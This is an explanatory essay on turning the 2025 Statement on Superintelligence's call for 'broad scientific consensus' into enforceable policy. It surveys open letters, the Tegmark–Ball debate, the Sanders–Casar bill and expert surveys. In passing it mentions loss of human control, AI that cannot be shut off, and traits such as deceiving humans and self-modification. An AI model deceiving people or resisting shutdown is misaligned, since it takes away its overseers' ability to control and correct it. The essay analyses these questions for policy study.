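# Can a scientific consensus on AI safety be written into policy?

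## What the main public statements on AI safety say

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Since 2023, researchers, executives and public figures have signed a series of short statements about the largest of these dangers. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms people until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. The statement does not define such a consensus or specify who would decide that it exists, so anyone turning it into law would have to settle both.

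### Three statements, 2023 to 2025

The earliest of the three best-known texts is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The six months passed without a pause, and the AI news site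 The Decoder later judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. The *Statement* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's staff checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, but Meta's leaders did not. Seven weeks after the release, Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,370 technologists and business people had signed a counter-letter denying that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity.

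The third text, also from the Future of Life Institute, is the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. AFP counted more than 700 signatories at launch (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025), and the statement's site has since shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

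The leaders of the big AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement, as Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* noted, though some of their employees did. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that named a priority but required nothing of them. The 2025 statement called for a halt to superintelligence development, and its preface says many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence. The leaders may have had different reasons for not signing, but a statement is harder to sign when it demands more.

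### Facts, values and requests

Each of the three texts mixes factual claims, which evidence could in principle refute, with value claims about what matters or who should decide, and with calls for action.

| Statement | Claims of fact | Claims of value | Call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI is starting to match people at general tasks; labs are in a race; nobody can reliably control the systems they build | Unelected tech leaders should not take such decisions; developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident of good effects | Labs: pause for at least six months. Governments: impose a moratorium if the labs do not |
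| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | AI carries some risk of human extinction (implied) | Reducing that risk belongs with preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Nothing beyond the priority itself |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade (in the preface); scientists do not yet agree that it will be safe (implied) | Nobody should build it without scientific agreement and public consent (implied) | A prohibition, with no addressee |

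The 2025 statement makes hardly any factual claims. Its preface lists "concerns", up to human extinction, without putting a probability on any of them, and the sentence that people sign calls for a prohibition without giving reasons. One signatory may believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while another may think the danger is small but still want voters to have a say. The seventy thousand signatures therefore show wide support for a prohibition, but they are poor evidence of what scientists believe about the danger, even though the statement makes ending the prohibition depend on what scientists believe.

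The organisers had a more modest aim. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both wrote in their prefaces that they wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, so that people can act on it together. A list of names can do that without defining any terms, but a law needs definitions.

### Terms for turning a goal into law

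Operationalising a goal means restating it so that an official or a court can decide from evidence whether someone has met it. For example, a blood alcohol limit, together with a roadside breath test, operationalises the goal that nobody should drive drunk. The limit doesn't match the goal exactly, since some drivers are dangerous below it and others would get home safely above it, but a police officer can apply it without debating what "drunk" means.

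Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour on a particular street, fixes in advance what the law allows. If the law instead sets a standard, such as a requirement to drive with reasonable care, a judge decides whether the driver took enough care given the fog, the children on the pavement and the state of the brakes.

The other distinction is between ex ante control, which applies before an activity or a harm occurs, and ex post control, which applies afterwards. The state uses ex ante control when it makes people pass a driving test before they may drive alone, and a court uses ex post control when it orders a careless driver to pay for the damage. Either kind can use rules or standards. For example, an examiner who passes or fails a learner on whether she "drives safely" applies a standard ex ante.

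The pause letter came fairly close to a rule. Its six-month period was easy to measure, and GPT-4 was a real system to compare others against, although the letter did not say how to measure "more powerful". It also called for some ex post control, since its list of needed institutions included liability for harm caused by AI. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence relies only on ex ante control, which suits a danger that might leave no courts to deal with the harm afterwards. Both of its conditions are standards rather than rules. Standards are common in law and often work well, but a judge, an examiner or an agency normally applies them, and the statement does not say who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

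### What the 2025 sentence leaves open

The call for a prohibition does not specify whether a national law, a treaty or an agreement among companies would be enough, or what would happen to a violator. The launch material is also inconsistent about whether the proposal is a ban. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts "want to ban it". It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

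Companies improve their models step by step, so the line between ordinary research and the "development" of superintelligence that the statement would forbid could fall anywhere along the way. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the statement to cover only acts with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about, which would leave most work alone for some years. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement quoted in the same post, could not see how existing research would continue under it.

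**Superintelligence.** The preface describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release describes AI "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every living person at three quarters of all cognitive tasks and was mediocre at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the preface's. Neither text lists the tasks or specifies a margin. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) set a much lower bar, describing the statement's target as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it explained as AI that does many tasks better than people.

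The sentence makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting the prohibition, but it doesn't specify which scientists count, what share of them must agree, or how to establish that they do. AI researchers know the systems best, but many of them work for the companies that the prohibition would bind. The press release's summary doesn't mention scientists and describes a prohibition until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable". This is a different condition, because scientists could wrongly agree that a technology is safe, or still be arguing about one that already is.

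No activity is free of risk, so anyone writing "safely" into policy has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the statement's supporters do not agree on a level. In the press release, Bengio wanted systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The blogger thezvi, who also signed, would accept a risk of catastrophe that is "not zero, but far lower" than today's. The pause letter is itself inconsistent about the level. It called for systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but its footnote cites as precedent the OECD's AI principles, whose standard is only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

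The word "**controllably**" does not specify whether control by a company is enough, or whether a government or the wider public must be able to step in. This matters because a system that obeys its owner perfectly may still endanger everyone else.

**Public buy-in.** The sentence does not specify which public must consent or for how long, though a project in one country could put people everywhere at risk. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament would each measure something different.

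Under the statement's wording, scientists must agree that development "will be" done safely, which is a forecast about how particular developers will behave. Agreement that it *can* be done safely would be easier to reach, because it requires only that some safe method exists, whether or not a hurried company would use it. The prohibition is also "not lifted before" there is both scientific consensus and public support. Read strictly, this makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition after both were met and still be faithful to the text.

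### How other texts compare

On 22 September 2025, a month before the Statement on Superintelligence, another group of scientists and former politicians launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross, and insisted that these be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call does not make any limits operational itself. As Gizmodo pointed out, it leaves governments to choose the limits and offers only examples, such as a ban on AI that people cannot shut off.

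A coalition of unions, faith groups and advocacy organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. It repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word, except that scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", which is a weaker condition. Other clauses are more concrete. For example, powerful systems must have an off-switch, which an inspector could test for. However, the signatories commit only to "the spirit" of the principles.

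The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in late July 2026. By the end of 28 July, 1,134 people from frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, had signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories worry about AI that automates AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", without asking anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei signed this letter and that Altman said OpenAI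 had helped shape its language. Company leaders who had not backed a prohibition were willing to back preparations for a possible slowdown.

Two months later, on 21 September 2026, a group of presidents, prime ministers and ministers published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model and asks UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Three days later, civil society groups released AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". The statement again doesn't specify what level of safety is enough, but it adds proposals for oversight. The groups write that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits".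 They want governments to build on those limits to establish one common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an independent authority to make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems that a company uses only internally. Auditors would choose the scope of their own tests and publish what they find.

Of these texts, the September statement goes furthest in describing who would apply a standard, and it does so without relying on scientific consensus. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, which still freely invokes expert agreement. The institute's release of 18 November 2026, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, opens with "Experts agree" and later quotes its chief executive as saying "most experts believe". It cites no survey for either claim.

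## Whether a statement should be vague on purpose

The Statement on Superintelligence leaves its terms open on purpose. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people should first agree that they want a prohibition, and that experts and legislators can settle the wording once the political will exists. His critics reply that nobody can sensibly support a prohibition without knowing how it would work. Anyone drafting such a statement has to decide at the outset whether to define its terms, because that determines how much policy goes into the text.

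### The October 2025 exchange

The argument broke out soon after the launch, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded much of it. The main objection came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the statement silly and counterproductive, and argued that any version detailed enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". He reasoned that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible. An effective ban would therefore need a global body strong enough to stop everyone, and Ball thought such a body would itself be dangerous.

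Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd because Krishnan had also said he did not expect even human-level AI soon, and if so, the ban would stop very little for years. Mowshowitz also complained that the two critics allowed for only two outcomes, a global authority with unchecked power or superintelligence at the first opportunity. He added that a pledge to build superintelligence at the first opportunity would not feel nice to sign either.

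Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended vague statements of intent. He argued that people can first make it common knowledge that they care about something and then come up with specific plans. He doubted that a prohibition would have to take the form Ball assumed, and he asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence, with no conditions. The "until proven safe" condition worried him. He explained why more fully in a later debate with Tegmark, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that researchers have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that if the law allows only one officially approved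 group to do this, that group ends up with a monopoly on the technology. A permanent ban would not require such a group.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, had assumed the opposite. He guessed that its authors had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed, and suspected that Ball would also have objected to "never", though in different words.

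There is now a little evidence on this point. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but objected to making the ban permanent and to the United States imposing it alone. Marcus is only one critic, but Kokotajlo would have predicted his reaction.

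Simeon Campos, the founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, challenged the assumption about centralised power. He argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in a single body, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz would accept a low enough risk, but he did not believe anyone could prove a superintelligence safe.

A workable version of the prohibition in the 2025 statement might be less appealing to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out what the prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point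 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the known ones, and some kinds of AI research would be illegal. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council.

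Scher and colleagues think their agreement is worthwhile, but they acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, open some paths to authoritarian abuse and end the American lead, and that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Ball was right that the detailed version is much harder to like than the one-sentence statement. But Scher and colleagues also write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, which is Alexander's reason for starting with the statement.

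### The common-knowledge argument

Suppose a member of Congress privately thinks the race to superintelligence should stop, but assumes her colleagues would consider her a crank for saying so. If her colleagues privately share her view and her fear, nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as confirmation that the others disagree. A long public list of signatories that includes admirals and Nobel laureates can break this pattern even if it contains no new information about AI.

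A poll helps a drafter less, because it gives her percentages but no allies. The institute published one alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark often says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to get this figure by counting everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion, so the 64% is the better number for a drafter to use.

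Some people inside AI companies are afraid to sign first. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025) describes someone at a leading company who would have signed if not for the likely effect on his career. Tegmark invited such people to email him a promise to sign if some number of their colleagues did too, with each person choosing the number. For example, suppose five employees would each sign only if the other four did. Acting separately, none of them would sign, but if each sent Tegmark a conditional promise, all five could sign on the same day.

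A list of signatories can create common knowledge only of what all its readers take the statement to mean, and here they agree on little. The statement's preface describes the signatories as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", and a person can oppose a rush without wanting a legal prohibition. Alexander and Ball had both read the short statement closely, but when Alexander described the kind of policy he had in mind, Ball replied that it sounded like "an entirely different policy outcome" from the one the statement suggested. The list did establish that a great many prominent people from opposing political camps are unhappy with the race to superintelligence.

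### Child labour and child pornography

In the debate, Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". His best argument for this is historical. During the October exchange he pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". In his own post and in the debate, his example was child pornography. An objector could have asked whether a child is someone under 16 or under 18, and what counts as pornography. He said people first agreed broadly that there should be some kind of ban, and experts and legislators then worked out the details.

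Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz conceded this but was not convinced that it mattered, since the principle seemed the same to him.

A vague ban can guide officials only if they can recognise the plain cases. An inspector enforcing a ban on child labour who finds a seven-year-old working at a loom does not need to know whether the legal limit will be 14 or 16. The exact limit determines what happens to fifteen-year-olds, and if legislators put it in the wrong place, they can see the results and move it.

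The clear case of superintelligence is a finished system that outperforms every living person at essentially everything. An official might well recognise such a system, but by then the prohibition would have failed. To enforce it in time, she would have to recognise superintelligence while a company was still developing it, and a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to next year's AI office assistant. If the signatories who fear extinction are right about the stakes, legislators also could not count on being able to correct a definition that turned out to be too narrow.

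The meaning of "superintelligence" is also less stable than that of "child". Tegmark complained in the debate that Mark Zuckerberg talks about superintelligence as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, told the institute that when big tech companies talk about building superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves ads. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Campaigners who leave a term undefined rely on other people to keep using it in roughly the same way until drafting starts.

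The Sanders–Casar bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Officials could test for abilities like these today, which is better than waiting until superintelligence exists. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The officials enforcing it would have to decide which of today's products violate it, and they could not work that out from the agreement that superintelligence is dangerous.

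The historical comparison supports part of Tegmark's argument. Campaigners can build political will before anyone has drafted a law, and they would probably wait a long time if they insisted on a draft first. But the comparison does not show that definitions are details that can be settled later. Changing the age limit in a child-labour law affects the older children, while changing the definition in a superintelligence law could determine whether it covers nothing that exists or most of the industry.

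The vague wording of Tegmark's statement made him and Ball look further apart than they were. In the debate, Tegmark took a more specific position. He said that a law would not need to define superintelligence, because it could require developers to show that their systems will not cause certain harms. Ball disliked that idea too, but less. He said that, depending on the specifics, he would have been open to a statement asking for guarantees that AI companies could back with tests of their models, and that he would not have had the same "visceral negative reaction" to it.

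### How a sentence gets its signatures

Some of the vagueness comes from the way organisers collect names, because each extra detail gives someone a reason to refuse. One common method is to ask the people whose signatures matter most what they would sign, write a draft to fit, and revise it until none of them has a serious objection. Scientific bodies seem to produce their position statements in much the same way. AI safety researchers who discuss these campaigns believe that the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 came out of a long process of this kind, and that the organisers of the 2025 statement secured some of the best-known signatories before circulating it more widely in private. Once people have signed, the wording is hard to improve, because the organisers would have to ask every signatory whether the new version is still acceptable.

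Leaving the details out loses signatures as well. Another group of campaigners privately circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mostly to safety researchers outside the big companies, and kept finding that people who agreed with it would not sign. Some thought a key term was ambiguous. Others would not support a permanent ban, or wanted the text to include a way to lift it. Some would have signed if the statement had mentioned their own main concern, and others felt that a position on policy needed more thought than a statement of fact. The campaigners replied that no ban is permanent, since a later government can repeal it. The 2025 statement does include a way to lift the ban, but that provision bothered Ball.

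The comments under Tegmark's post contain similar refusals. One commenter, evidently an OpenAI employee, would not sign because the text was "vague, hard to operationalize". He expected a prohibition based on it to push companies and countries into developing AI in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Another had signed the 2023 sentence and liked the condition about scientific consensus, but refused because of the condition about public buy-in. He did not trust polls or referendums with a decision this large, and gave Brexit as his example. The AI companies' leaders did not sign either, although Tegmark writes that he personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies.

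Some people who signed also had reservations. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences. Another signatory, commenting on thezvi's post, wanted the prohibition to cover artificial general intelligence too, arguing that anyone developing it would also be on the way to superintelligence. Someone replied that there probably wouldn't be enough agreement for that.

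Some people won't sign a precise statement because they prefer a different policy, and others won't sign a vague one because its meaning is unclear. Researchers whose work involves exact definitions may well be overrepresented in the second group, which would be another reason not to read a vague statement's list of signatories as a survey of experts.

More detail does not always break up a coalition. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Bengio, Bannon and Rice signed both the declaration and the 2025 statement. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, also signed the declaration. However, its signatories endorsed only its spirit.

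### Different reasons for the same signature

In the debate, Ball predicted that many signatories had much more "nebulous" worries than Tegmark's own fear of losing control of the machines. Tegmark, who had talked to many of the first signatories, agreed. Loss of control was central for national security figures such as Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since a superintelligence that overthrew the US government would be as much of a threat as a foreign power that did. Tegmark said Bannon and Sanders both fear that superintelligence would make workers obsolete and leave them dependent on handouts. Conservatives dislike state handouts because they see them as socialism, he said, while Sanders and others on the left dislike handouts from companies because of the power they would give to a few people in San Francisco. Religious leaders were concerned about human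 dignity, and some saw the pursuit of superintelligence as an attempt by atheists to build a god.

Signatories can set these differences aside while they are only deciding whether to object, but that would become hard once somebody proposed lifting the prohibition. Suppose scientists agreed that superintelligence could be kept under control. Bengio might be satisfied, since his comment in the institute's press release is about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore said in the same release that creating such machines is immoral and "completely unnecessary", so a proof of safety would not resolve his objection. Nor would it resolve the objection of someone who signed to protect jobs, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still put everyone out of work.

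Ball worried about who would then apply the test. He said he would oppose even a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not much fear the outcome. He was more concerned that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, with a broad mandate to consider whether a model might be dangerous or eliminate jobs, could block one that was good for society overall. Tegmark accepted that this could happen. He wanted to decide whether there should be any safety standards separately from what they should be, and said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement about not overthrowing the government. That might be a sensible first law, but it would give Moore and the signatories who wanted to protect jobs very little of what they signed for.

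Vague wording is only part of the cause, since the pause letter made a fairly precise request and its signatories were just as divided. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", another respondent had not read the whole letter, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in it. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment. Many signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, and some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who ignored the email. Still, the interviews suggest that people sign to send a rough signal, regardless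 of the specific request in the text. An organiser who wants to know whether a coalition would stay together once a law was drafted needs to ask its members what law they would accept, as well as collecting their signatures.

The pause letter may also have done lasting harm to the cause it was meant to help. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. In his view, it weakened the later extinction statement, and opponents have used it for years "as a club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI. They claim that such people must have wanted the pause then or want one now, which he says is usually untrue. This is one participant's impression, and he offers no count of such attacks. If he is right, a specific request that fails can be used even against people who never supported it. But opponents can also attack a vague request by supplying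 their own meaning, as Krishnan did when he called the 2025 text a "Stop AI" letter.

In September 2026 there was still agreement on the general sentiment. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that both men thought AI was dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was moving too slowly. Eight days later, Sanders and Casar published their bill, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, told Roll Call that the two sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

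## Measuring whether experts agree, and on what

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition in force until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe, so anyone applying it needs a way to find out what scientists think. People have tried counting signatures, surveying researchers, putting questions to a standing panel, and asking a large group of experts to write a report together. The results can look contradictory, largely because these methods measure different things.

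### Signatures and surveys

Nobody can calculate a percentage from an open letter, because the organisers publish how many people signed but not how many read it and declined. Many signatories are also not scientists. The pause letter of 2023 collected more than twenty times as many signatures as the counter-letter that dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity. The gap could mean that the pause letter's view is far more common among AI researchers, or only that its organisers contacted more people.

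A survey of a defined group can measure what share of respondents holds a view. The best known comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similar. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, there were four wordings of this question, and everyone who completed the survey answered two questions of this kind. One wording produced a median of 10% and the others 5%.

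Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. Those who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Grace and colleagues had checked participation and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could compare only groups they could identify, and nobody knows what the researchers who did not take part think.

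Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a newer and larger survey, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a different question: "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, and alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in 4.0%. Malicious use came up most often, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

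Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it does correct the impression that AI researchers think about little else. But it does not contradict the 2023 survey, because the 5% is a probability and the 3.4% is a share of people. A researcher who believes AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity might still answer an open question with "misinformation", because she sees it every day. People tend to answer open questions with what comes to mind first, while a question about extinction requires them to give a number for something they may hardly have considered. Neither figure shows whether scientists agree that superintelligence will be built safely.

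### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly sends questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as to members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests).

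The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether they have changed their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three quarters of the returning panellists changed their answers by no more than one level.

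The next round, in May and June 2026, dealt with catastrophes, meaning events in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two possible futures. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10%. The second future is closer to what the signatories of the 2025 statement fear. In that future, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

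The experts also gave a 62% chance, compared with the public's 35%, that AI will cause at least one event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Yet in the earlier round, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. An expert can expect serious accidents and still want the technology, so people drafting policy shouldn't treat a high estimate of risk as support for a ban.

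A median forecast also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert adopted the same central guess, about half of that variation would remain.

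The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A single measurement cannot show which of the two futures will happen, but this one is a reason to give more weight to the panel's 10% than to its 2%.

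Some of the panel's questions are about future opinion rather than future events. In an early round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after critics pointed out the difference. The difference matters for a law that depends on consensus, because experts can predict that their colleagues will agree on something without believing it themselves.

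Past accuracy does not settle whose forecasts about 2100 to trust either. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate.

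### Reports that experts write together

Surveys collect separate opinions, whereas a joint report requires people to read the same evidence and settle on a text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to use, and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility. The report's findings have therefore survived wide review, but a disclaimer makes clear that contributors do not necessarily believe all of them.

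Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the possibility that people lose control of AI. They give no percentages, but they trace the disagreement to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This is more useful to someone drafting policy than another median estimate, because it identifies what people would have to find out before the disagreement could narrow.

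Such a report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and reports that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think researchers should work on. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and government safety institutes. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all support the 2025 statement, sat on the steering committee. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds of written comments and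 discussed it at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

This is the broadest agreement among AI experts so far, and it was possible because of its subject. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document", and point out that competitors can share much of this research with little or no loss to themselves. A company can agree that somebody should study how to control powerful AI without agreeing to stop building it. A process designed to find common ground also leaves out whatever the participants couldn't agree on, and the text doesn't record how many of them objected to what.

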